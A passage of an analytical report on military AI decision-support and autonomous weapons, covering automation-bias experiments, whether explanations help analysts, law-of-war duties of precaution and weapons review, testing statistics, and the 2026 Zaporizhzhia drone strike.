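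Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers can't show that it does. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

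The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks too high, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. It reports 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. A cadet who identified a plane correctly and then got the same answer from the AI would therefore seem to count as having rejected its advice.

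In an Australian experiment, AI labels, whether correct or wrong, made no significant difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 81 trainees film clips of a stranger approaching or passing a friendly soldier. The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

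These results probably differ largely because of what people could check. The Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to rely on when the robot disagreed. An analyst looking at a blurred vehicle in a drone's video may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

### When the system explains its advice

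The participants in those experiments received advice without reasons. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with two colleagues and describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), reports two experiments that did include explanations. The team built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran the experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed that gap. According to the abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanations also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice.

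In this experiment, the closest to real targeting, explanations made soldiers less reluctant to approve the machine's targets. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the targets were sound, so the experiment doesn't settle whether explanations help; if the targets were unsound, the explanations made matters worse. The researchers found no automation bias, but they compared advice from a machine with advice from people, so soldiers who accepted too many bad targets from both would show no bias. The result is therefore compatible with Holbrook's, and Shereshevsky also warns against relying too much on a single study.

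In a civilian experiment published in 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, with and without explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the experiment and reports that explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. It also reports that participants decided much less well than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have, mainly because they misjudged when to accept the AI's advice.

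Later studies haven't found a style of explanation that reliably solves this. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared plain advice with advice that pointed to important features, showed similar examples, or did both. None of these explanations improved people's reliance on the AI. Explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. A targeting system that justified its recommendations this way might show an analyst photographs of three known launchers that resemble the truck on the screen, and these could persuade the analyst that a farm truck is a launcher.

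*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found a more encouraging result. Participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that answered one question in five wrongly. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. With hard mazes, the highlighted path made people less likely to accept wrong answers, probably because anyone can check whether a path crosses a wall, and doing so is much quicker than solving a hard maze from scratch.

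Most explanations of a target, including heat maps, don't allow that kind of check. A link to a sharper photograph of the same vehicle, taken an hour earlier, might help more. It would explain less about the software, but the analyst could use it to catch a mistake.

Across the wider research, the average effect of explanations is modest. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined earlier experiments and found that people performed better with help from an AI that provided explanations, but that the explanations weren't the decisive reason. A later analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), still describes the findings as inconsistent. Some studies report gains, while others find negligible or negative effects.

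### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time, and armies buy these systems to save time. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn and colleagues describe how a US Army unit using the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

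Shereshevsky gives the example of human staff who find a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. If each target took twenty minutes to check, one analyst would need almost seventeen hours to check a day's list. Longer explanations would add to the reading. Horowitz and Kahn found some sign of this pressure in their aircraft task. When the adviser was an AI, people changed their answer about three and a half percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the plane.

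Good performance can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has just checked 200 correct recommendations may not check the next one carefully. Experience doesn't always prevent these errors either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* mentions a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag.

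A plausible explanation may add to this by making the analyst feel that they have examined the target when they have only read the system's case for attacking it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people also defer to a machine because it spreads the blame if things go wrong, a motive known as "moral buffering". An explanation could strengthen that motive by giving the analyst something to cite afterwards.

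The same team worries that people who hand hard ethical judgements to a machine for years may lose the ability to make them, much as muscles weaken without use. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, and a twenty-minute experiment can't measure a loss of skill that happens over years.

A better explanation on the screen won't change much if commanders order analysts to approve every target above a certain score. An analyst could understand exactly why the system had picked a house and still have orders to approve it. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that searches databases for suspected fighters, said that operators had only seconds to consider each person. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably mistaken, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

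### Answering first, showing doubt and studying failures

One common proposal is to make analysts commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in Holbrook's experiments and both aircraft studies did this, but Holbrook's still deferred to the machine most of the time. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, to support the broader idea that the best designs push people to question a system's output and verify it independently. For targeting, that might mean that analysts write down what they see in the raw image before the label appears, and that any disagreement goes to a colleague who has seen neither answer. An army that did this would lose some of the speed it bought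 the system for.

Displaying a system's uncertainty is easier than explaining its decisions. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people compared two programs shown with different percentages and put more trust in the one with the better figures. This shows that people can use numbers to tell a good system from a poor one, but an analyst also has to spot a good system's occasional wrong answers. That requires calibrated figures, meaning that nine in ten of the targets shown at 90% are real. A raw score, such as the truck's 0.90 in the earlier example, may not be calibrated, and even a figure calibrated on a desert test range may be wrong in a town.

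The information a display gives about uncertainty seems to matter too. People deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it told them it could be wrong. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. In the matched public sample, the same descriptions made almost no difference. Telling soldiers how far a system has been tested may therefore work better than a general warning, at least for people who have learned to ask about testing.

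There is less evidence for training people on a system's failures, and some of it complicates the case for doing so. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people relied on a decision aid more after learning why it made errors. Greater reliance is useful if the aid performs better than its users, but harmful if it performs worse. Soldiers who learn that a classifier performs poorly with shadows might conclude that they can trust it in all other conditions.

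A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A one-day course might move soldiers from the least background to the moderate level, where people changed their answers most often. But the researchers didn't train anyone. They measured the background people already had, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. A better test would randomly assign some soldiers to practise on the system's failures, then give all of them new cases in which some of the advice was wrong.

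### When there is no recommendation to reject

In all these experiments, people saw advice and could refuse it. Holbrook's participants, for example, had to choose to fire. An autonomous weapon fires unless its supervisor stops it, so the main danger is that the supervisor fails to notice a problem. Kahn and colleagues say that their experiment couldn't measure this kind of error, because participants could make corrections only after receiving advice. The finding about experienced pilots is more directly relevant, and it isn't reassuring. A supervisor may benefit less from an explanation of each selected target than from an alarm when something unusual comes into view, provided there is time to react.

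A useful explanation of an unsupervised weapon, given before launch, would lead users to launch it where it will hit lawful targets and hold back where it won't. Researchers could test explanations by showing commanders surveillance footage of several areas, explaining the weapon in different ways, and asking where they would launch it. The researchers could then run the weapon's software on the footage to see what it would have attacked.

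The closest existing work is on unarmed drones. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes the COGLE project, in which users had to choose the better of two AI-controlled drones for delivering supplies in the mountains. The system explained the advantages of a drone's plan in words and marked obstacles on a picture. In one of its studies, explanations shown after each decision had only a small effect on how well people identified the better of two imperfect drones. *From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project, includes a planned experiment for military settings to test whether explanations of object detection support justified trust or cause overreliance when the system's reliability changes.

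For a commander, the most useful explanation may be a short calculation. Suppose a weapon attacks a share d of the launchers it encounters and, by mistake, a share f of the farm trucks. If launchers make up a share p of the vehicles on a road and the rest are farm trucks, the share of its attacks that hit launchers is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a weapon attacks 90% of the launchers it encounters and 2% of the farm trucks. If half the vehicles on a road are launchers and the rest are farm trucks, about 98% of its attacks would be on launchers. But if only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, then among 10,000 vehicles it would attack 90 of the 100 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 farm trucks, so more than two-thirds of its attacks would be on farm trucks.

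The software is the same on both roads, so a commander told only that it spares 98% of farm trucks might launch on either. To choose well, the commander also needs an estimate of p, which has to come from people or sensors that have monitored the road.

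## Does the law of war require an explanation, or only a reliable weapon?

A commander can know how often a weapon mistakes farm trucks for rocket launchers without knowing how its software tells them apart. Lawyers disagree about whether knowing the error rate is enough for a lawful launch, because the law of war has no rule about explainability. Some infer a need for explanations from older duties to check targets, limit civilian harm and review new weapons. Others think a commander with a reliable weapon can meet all those duties without an explanation.

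### Duties before an attack

Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 sets out the principle of precaution. It begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, then lists the precautions described earlier, such as verifying the target. Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's journal, uses Article 57 as the main source on precaution.

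Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. That is difficult with a weapon that nobody can recall. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mentions munitions that search for radars but can't recognise civilians nearby. If a bus stops beside the radar after launch, such a weapon will continue its attack, and the commander may not learn about the bus in time.

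Attackers only have to take feasible precautions. According to WIPO's treaty records, Algeria declared when it joined the Protocol that feasibility depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, whether a commander has to look again before launching may depend on having a surveillance drone over the road.

Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Some weapons are unlawful wherever an army uses them, including those that nobody can aim at a specific military target. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated as indiscriminate because its users couldn't direct it at particular targets in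 Zagreb. An army can still break the law with a weapon that passes this test, for example by firing a precise missile at a school.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers normally consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. Commanders may then assume the weapon is lawful, as long as they respect any limits the review has set. Much of the argument about explanations therefore concerns what the reviewers need to understand, because commanders don't have to repeat the engineers' work.

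Even simple software is hard to review. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, warns that many of the people involved lack legal expertise and struggle to turn abstract principles into specifications, so their reviews may overlook important factors.

The United States, Israel and India haven't joined the Protocol, but they still have many of the same duties. Much of the law of war is also customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed a treaty. The ICRC bases the protection of civilians from direct attack on both a treaty article and a customary rule, and the main precautions in Article 57 have customary counterparts too. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must formally review new weapons. The United States does so under its own policy. Kwik and Van Engers point out that skipping the review doesn't make an indiscriminate weapon lawful, so every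 state has reason to review its weapons.

### What the commander knew

In late 1944, German troops under General Lothar Rendulic burned down much of Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. Rendulic expected Soviet forces to pursue his troops and wanted to leave nothing the enemy could use, but the pursuit didn't come. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg decided that the destruction had been unnecessary. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge, because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

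Later courts have put more weight on what an attacker ought to have known. In 2003 the Yugoslav tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under this test, an honest belief doesn't excuse a commander who ignored the evidence.

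Suppose a test report states that a weapon attacks 2% of the farm trucks it encounters. A commander who launches it over a busy farm road can't use not having read the report as a defence. But if nobody tested the weapon on farm trucks, the commander had no figure to consider. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of research by the UN's disarmament institute, describes the resulting paradox. Military staff may not be responsible for a particular failure they had no reason to expect, yet they know that every autonomous system sometimes fails, which might itself be a reason to expect harm.

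A test based only on what commanders knew would favour armies that learned as little as possible about their weapons. The Article 36 review partly corrects this, since a state can't decide whether a weapon is lawful without finding out what it does.

### Why a commander might need reasons

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Scott Sullivan compares commanders with police officers, who must state the evidence for an arrest. He argues that the legality of an attack often depends on whether the attacker's stated reasons are true.

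His best example concerns civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. The US Navy's handbook for commanders does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from the facts available. A soldier who sees a man carrying shells to a mortar has such facts, but an officer who knows only that a program has labelled the man a fighter does not, and may find it hard to make any honest determination.

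Proportionality raises a similar problem. Sullivan cites Germany's position that nobody can assess military advantage by abstract calculation, and Canada's view that a commander must have an honest and reasonable expectation about what the attack will contribute. Suppose a program combines expected civilian deaths and expected military advantage into a single score. An officer who sees only the score can't tell how many deaths the program treated as acceptable for destroying one launcher.

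Both examples fit decision-support systems better than autonomous weapons. In each, an officer receives a recommendation and has to judge it, whereas a commander who launches a Harpy receives none. That commander may have excellent reasons for the launch, such as good intelligence that hostile radars are operating in the area and that no civilian equipment there emits similar signals. Those reasons don't depend on understanding any individual match.

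Commanders have to predict the harm from an attack and choose precautions against it, and they can't do either if they don't know when an autonomous weapon is likely to fail. Kwik and Van Engers list some of what commanders would need to consider, including how many other people and vehicles are in the area, how those might affect the software, and which countermeasures the enemy might use.

They illustrate this with the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which the system shot down two friendly aircraft. An inquiry found that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses. The operators therefore didn't know about them and couldn't guard against them. Someone should have told the operators when the system was likely to make mistakes, but they didn't need a heat map of each radar track.

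Kwik and Van Engers accept that a commander in the field can't be expected to study an algorithm while lives are at risk. They want engineers to make the software interpretable during development, find its weaknesses and pass on what they learn. Reviewers could then approve a weapon on conditions, such as a ban on using it near farms, and commanders could follow those conditions without knowing much about the software. If a weapon is too opaque for anyone to do this, Kwik and Van Engers think using it could breach the law.

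### Wood's case for predictability

The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people overrate explanations. He assumes that armies act in good faith and set their weapons conservatively, letting some real targets escape to avoid attacking the wrong things. He also leaves out weapons that keep learning after launch.

His argument starts with weapons that militaries have used for decades, such as anti-radar missiles, anti-tank munitions that detect heavy vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and anti-missile guns on ships that judge a threat mostly by its speed and direction. Most of these weapons contain no AI, so there is no opaque model to explain. Their users need to know when each weapon works and when it doesn't, and they can learn that in training without becoming engineers.

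The engineer Cummings (2026) agrees that most AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, but adds that armies are working hard to introduce neural networks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) emphasizes the systems already in service more, and warns that the newer ones can be hard to interpret and can perform worse over time. Wood's point about older weapons is sound, but it becomes less relevant as armies replace them.

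How much an army needs to understand about a weapon depends on what an error could do. Wood thinks opacity can be harmless even in a neural network. Researchers have trained AI pilots for dogfights between fighter jets, and nobody can fully explain all their manoeuvres. But an AI pilot in a dogfight is unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy jet, so Wood sees little danger in unexplained manoeuvres.

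He then discusses an example from Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN institute, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into them. He cares whether people can predict how the drone will respond to a given obstacle, and they can learn that from tests.

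Wood argues that explanations have no value during an attack by an unsupervised weapon, because nobody is there to read them. An explanation before launch would be little better, because it would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target. That would make it either too long to use or too selective to trust.

Salmanowitz offers a possible exception. An engineer could program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria, so software would check the explanation even if no person did. For example, the weapon might abort if the explanation for a match didn't include a launch tube. But this would protect civilians only if the explanation were faithful, and the experiments with scrambled networks showed how easily explanation methods can produce unfaithful ones.

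Supervised weapons have someone to read their explanations, but Wood expects bad explanations to mislead that person. In an example he borrows, a heat map showing why a network classified a picture as a husky looked almost the same as one showing why the picture might be of a flute. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality. They might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the weapon, or that a soldier trained on one system can easily switch to another, and cut back on training.

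Wood would rather have soldiers work with one system for a long time, much as a handler works with a military dog. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, yet its handler often knows what it will do. Wood describes his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniff. One means Buddy suspects there is food nearby, and a more frantic one means he knows there is. If Wood explained the difference to a stranger, the stranger would still ask, "More frantic than what?" An animal psychologist might explain dogs in general better than Wood can but still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

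Standards for other safety-critical technologies provide some support for Wood. The ICRC (2019) has compared autonomous weapons with industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars. The standards it describes for those machines cover human supervision, the ability to switch them off, reliability, predictability and limits on where they operate, but not explanations of individual decisions.

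### Dogs, soldiers and software

A handler learns a dog's habits by staying close to it and watching it hundreds of times, but a munition like the Harpy flies only once, out of its commander's sight. Soldiers could practise with its software in a simulator, but the simulator would show them only the conditions its makers had thought of. Wood's proposal therefore suits a reusable drone with a dedicated crew much better than it suits the weapons that are hardest to supervise.

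A dog's mistakes are also confined to that dog. If it learns to attack people carrying umbrellas, its handler can take it off duty, but if an image classifier learns the same thing, every weapon running that version has the fault. Kwik and Van Engers therefore stress that an army needs to find out quickly why a weapon failed, before other units use identical ones.

Boothby accepts that people also make errors, and probably more of them as the pace of war increases. But he argues that people can usually identify a human error, understand it and learn from it, whereas they may never find out what went wrong inside an AI system. This can be too generous to humans, because a frightened soldier may not know why he fired, or may invent a reason later. Still, an inquiry can question him, compare his answers with what others saw, and change how the army trains soldiers.

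Wood gives another example in which opacity wasn't the problem. He blames the USS Vincennes disaster on too much confidence in the ship's combat system, a badly designed display and poor communication. Kahn and colleagues, as described earlier, think the crew rejected a correct identification from that system. They and Wood disagree about whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little, but none of them suggests that explaining its internal workings would have saved the airliner.

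Wood thinks explainable AI can help engineers find faults before a weapon enters service and after something goes wrong, and he doesn't want armies to abandon it. Kwik and Van Engers also want most of the explaining to happen during development, so the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. They differ over whether engineers may skip the explaining when the test results are good enough.

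### Predictable, reliable and understandable

People often want military AI to be predictable and understandable, which *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats as separate qualities. A system is predictable if it does what its users expect, and understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does.

A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. An image classifier might behave so consistently in thousands of tests at one border crossing that guards can predict its output without understanding how it works. The Harpy's rule for matching radar signals is easy to understand, but a commander who doesn't know which radars will be switched on can't predict what it will hit.

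The ICRC also distinguishes predictability from reliability. Reliability is how often a system fails overall, and predictability is how well one can foresee its performance in a particular situation. Suppose a weapon classifies 98% of vehicles correctly in tests, and all of its errors happen in fog. If 5% of the test images were foggy, it got 40% of those wrong (2% out of 5%). A commander who knows only the overall figure might launch it in fog.

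Testers could discover the problem with fog without looking inside the software if they thought to sort their results by weather. Boothby worries that a system may get right answers in tests for wrong reasons, then apply the same logic elsewhere with disastrous results. Suppose every launcher in the test footage stood on bare earth. The classifier might have learned to treat any large vehicle on bare earth as a launcher. The weapon would then do very well in the tests but attack tractors in ploughed fields. An explanation that highlighted the ground could reveal this before anyone launched the weapon.

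### When the surroundings change

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where almost everything its sensors pick up is different. In war, the enemy also studies the weapon. Once enemy soldiers realise that it looks for launch tubes, they can cover the tubes or put pipes on other vehicles, and the error rates measured in testing no longer apply.

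Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that some failures of autonomous systems are inevitable but can't be anticipated. IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, concludes that an autonomous system can face so many combinations of inputs, stored data, missions and possible actions that testers can't try even a representative sample.

The arithmetic of testing is demanding even in a single, stable environment. Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon attacks fewer than one farm truck in a thousand. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of getting through n trucks without a mistake would be

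(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A weapon that misidentifies one farm truck in a thousand has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. It would therefore have to identify about 3,000 different farm trucks correctly, with no mistakes, before testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in a thousand. Three thousand pictures of the same ten trucks wouldn't be enough, and a result from summer might not hold in snow.

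Simulators make large numbers of tests affordable, but they can leave out the conditions that cause a system to fail. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings's paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues from experience with self-driving cars that some faults appear only in real-world testing. It recommends that governments build physical test ranges for military AI.

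Spazian and colleagues say legal reviewers would have to measure the weapon's reliability in the intended conditions, model how it might fail and with what effects, check that training and testing closely matched the place of use, and judge whether the people involved could foresee problems or respond to them. According to the summary, existing test methods aren't good enough for this and need a major overhaul. If the software keeps learning in service, reviewers may have to repeat their work regularly. Kwik and Van Engers suggest freezing the software after development, which would make it more predictable but less able to adapt to the enemy.

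Wood's standard works best where little changes. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea is used against roughly the same kinds of object each time, and a navy can gather years of results. Kwik and Van Engers mention that Israel used the Guardium, an uncrewed ground vehicle, autonomously only along the Gaza border, which it had mapped well. To decide whether old results still apply when it takes a weapon somewhere new, an army needs to know which features the software relies on and whether they still distinguish soldiers' vehicles from farmers'. Explanations are most useful when the army has not tested the weapon in the new place.

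### Why a good average isn't enough

Suppose an army does have accurate test results for the place where it will use a weapon. The weapon searches an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. It detects 95% of the lawful targets, wrongly identifies 2% of the other objects as targets, and attacks everything it identifies as a target.

| | Number | Attacked | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
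| Lawful targets | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Other objects | 980 | about 20 | about 960 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 39 | about 961 |

The weapon handles about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%. Yet about half of its attacks hit something that isn't a lawful target. As with the launchers on the road, mistaken attacks outnumber correct ones because lawful targets are rare.

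For 95% of its attacks to hit lawful targets, the weapon could mistakenly attack only one of the other 980 objects. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, and demonstrating a rate that low takes about 3,000 tests without an error.

The law doesn't specify what proportion would be enough. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that no single level of certainty applies to every attack. It also matters what the 980 objects are. If they are boulders and burnt-out wrecks, the false alarms waste ammunition. If they are inhabited farmhouses and family cars, a commander who expects half the attacks to hit them can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the targets.

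Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* describes Kwik's example of a commander whose weapon fires 13 shots at 8 targets, which could count as 13 attacks or as 8. If each activation of the weapon is a single attack, the commander judges the whole mission once, and an average may matter a lot. If each shot is an attack, the commander would have to judge each one separately, which might rule out autonomous weapons altogether. Kwik prefers to group strikes that are close together in time and place.

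A weapons review can properly rely on averages. Kwik and Van Engers cite the view that reviewers should judge a weapon by its overall performance, since no weapon is perfect and one malfunction doesn't make a whole type unlawful. But passing review doesn't show that a particular object is a lawful target.

Knowing why the weapon matched each object could make the figures more informative. Suppose the 39 attacks divide like this:

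| What the match relied on | Lawful targets | Other objects | Share that were lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raised launch tube | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| General shape only | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 49% |

The average of 49% describes neither group well. A commander who learned about the difference before launch could restrict the weapon to vehicles with raised tubes. It would then attack 14 lawful targets and one other object. Five more launchers would escape than without the restriction, but 19 other objects would be spared. Article 57 requires attackers to choose methods that reduce civilian harm where feasible, so an army that knew about a change like this would find it hard to justify ignoring it.

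Better evidence could help without an explanation of the software. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, both sensors would mistake only about 0.04% of the other objects for targets. The weapon would attack about 18 lawful targets and, on average, fewer than one other object. In practice, both sensors might mistake a truck carrying pipes for a target, so testers would need to count how often the two sensors make errors on the same object.

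### When performance can stand in for explanation

Requiring explanations might make a weapon less accurate. Wood says little about this, but the Asser Institute (2024) explains the problem, summarizing later work by Kwik and van Engers. Engineers usually make a model understandable by simplifying it, and a simpler model may predict less well. Suppose an army replaces the weapon in the first table with an understandable one that detects launchers equally well but mistakes 4% of other objects for launchers. It would wrongly attack about 39 objects instead of 20, and few of the people living there would accept that in return for clearer reasons.

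Engineers don't always face this choice. Sullivan doubts that opaque models are necessarily better. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hybrid targeting system that combines software trained on data with software that uses explicitly stated knowledge. In such a system, a neural network might identify a truck, while written rules prohibit any attack near a hospital. People could read the rules even if they couldn't explain how the network recognised the truck.

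Where there is a real conflict, Kwik and van Engers propose a way to resolve it in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023). They argue that the law of war sets a minimum for both qualities. Once a weapon meets both minimums, performance should take priority. If P is a model's performance and X its explainability, an army should choose the model with

the highest P, provided that P ≥ P₀ and X ≥ X₀

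where P₀ and X₀ are the legal minimums. A made-up choice between four models shows how this works. Suppose the law allowed a weapon to attack at most 3% of farm trucks and required engineers to be able to identify the conditions in which it fails.

| Model | Farm trucks attacked | What engineers can explain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | Every step | Too many errors |
| B | 2.5% | Most steps | Acceptable |
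| C | 2% | The conditions in which it fails | Best choice |
| D | 1% | Almost nothing | Too opaque |

The army should choose C over B, even though B is easier to explain, because C makes fewer mistakes and engineers can explain enough about it. Under this approach, an army has no reason to keep adding explanations if more civilians would die as a result, and it cannot choose D on test scores alone.

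Rejecting D is the hardest part to defend. If D attacked half as many farm trucks as C wherever the army used it, people would die because the army rejected it. The case against D is that nobody can be sure its 1% would hold on a new road, or work out what to fix if it didn't. That case weakens as the army gathers results from the places where it fights. The law gives no figure for either minimum, and there is no agreed scale for explainability, so two careful reviewers could apply the same rule and disagree about D.

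Boothby expects states to require more trustworthiness when a mistake would do more harm. He also predicts that a country fighting for survival will use any technology that gives it a significant advantage, even if some readings of the law might prohibit it. A requirement to explain everything might therefore have less effect in war than a moderate one that armies could meet.

On the evidence so far, Wood is right that a commander can lawfully launch some opaque weapons. The commander would need reliable results from similar surroundings, an estimate of what else is in the area, and limits on where and how long the weapon operates. Kwik and Van Engers are right that someone has to understand the software well enough to know when those results stop applying, but the law doesn't require that person to be the commander.

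Suppose all of this went well, and a weapon that attacks only one farm truck in a thousand still killed a farmer. The launch may have been lawful, and the commander could justify it with the test results, the traffic estimate and the limits on the mission. But that evidence would have been the same if the weapon had struck the truck behind the farmer's, so it can't explain why the weapon struck his.

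## What have survivors and families been told, and what are they owed?

The farmer in that example is invented, but investigators now have a real strike to examine. In July 2026, a Russian drone that reportedly had no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Nearly everything the public knows about how the drone chose its target comes from the Ukrainian side.

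### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July. It killed Oleksii Svirin (41), Roman Karpii (48) and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

The Ukrainian regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, reported two deaths and nine injuries the same day, one of them to an eight-year-old boy, according to bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). He said the drone had hit the grounds of the station (Шподарева, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, 2026). Later accounts corrected the number of deaths and the point of impact.

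Some Ukrainians already knew that Russia was using drones of this kind. On 1 July, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) reported a complaint by Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone expert who advises Ukraine's government. He said a Molniya, a small winged attack drone, had struck a Ukrainian military site while carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. Life.ru, which receives Russian state funding, presented this as progress by Russia's defence industry. Two days later, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that conventional drone detectors might miss the new version.

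The first detailed explanation of the deaths appeared in the New York Times on 24 August, seven weeks after the strike. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both summarise it. On this account, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and it stayed on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks so that it could pick the final target itself near the station. It failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks.

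Ukrainian officials and drone experts worked this out from wreckage and the way the drones flew. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, small computers that can run image-recognition software.

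The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it had chosen a tank before it crashed. Officials showed the reporters two other drones from the attack, each with an Nvidia module inside, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The public has to rely on the word of Ukrainian officials for what that drone contained.

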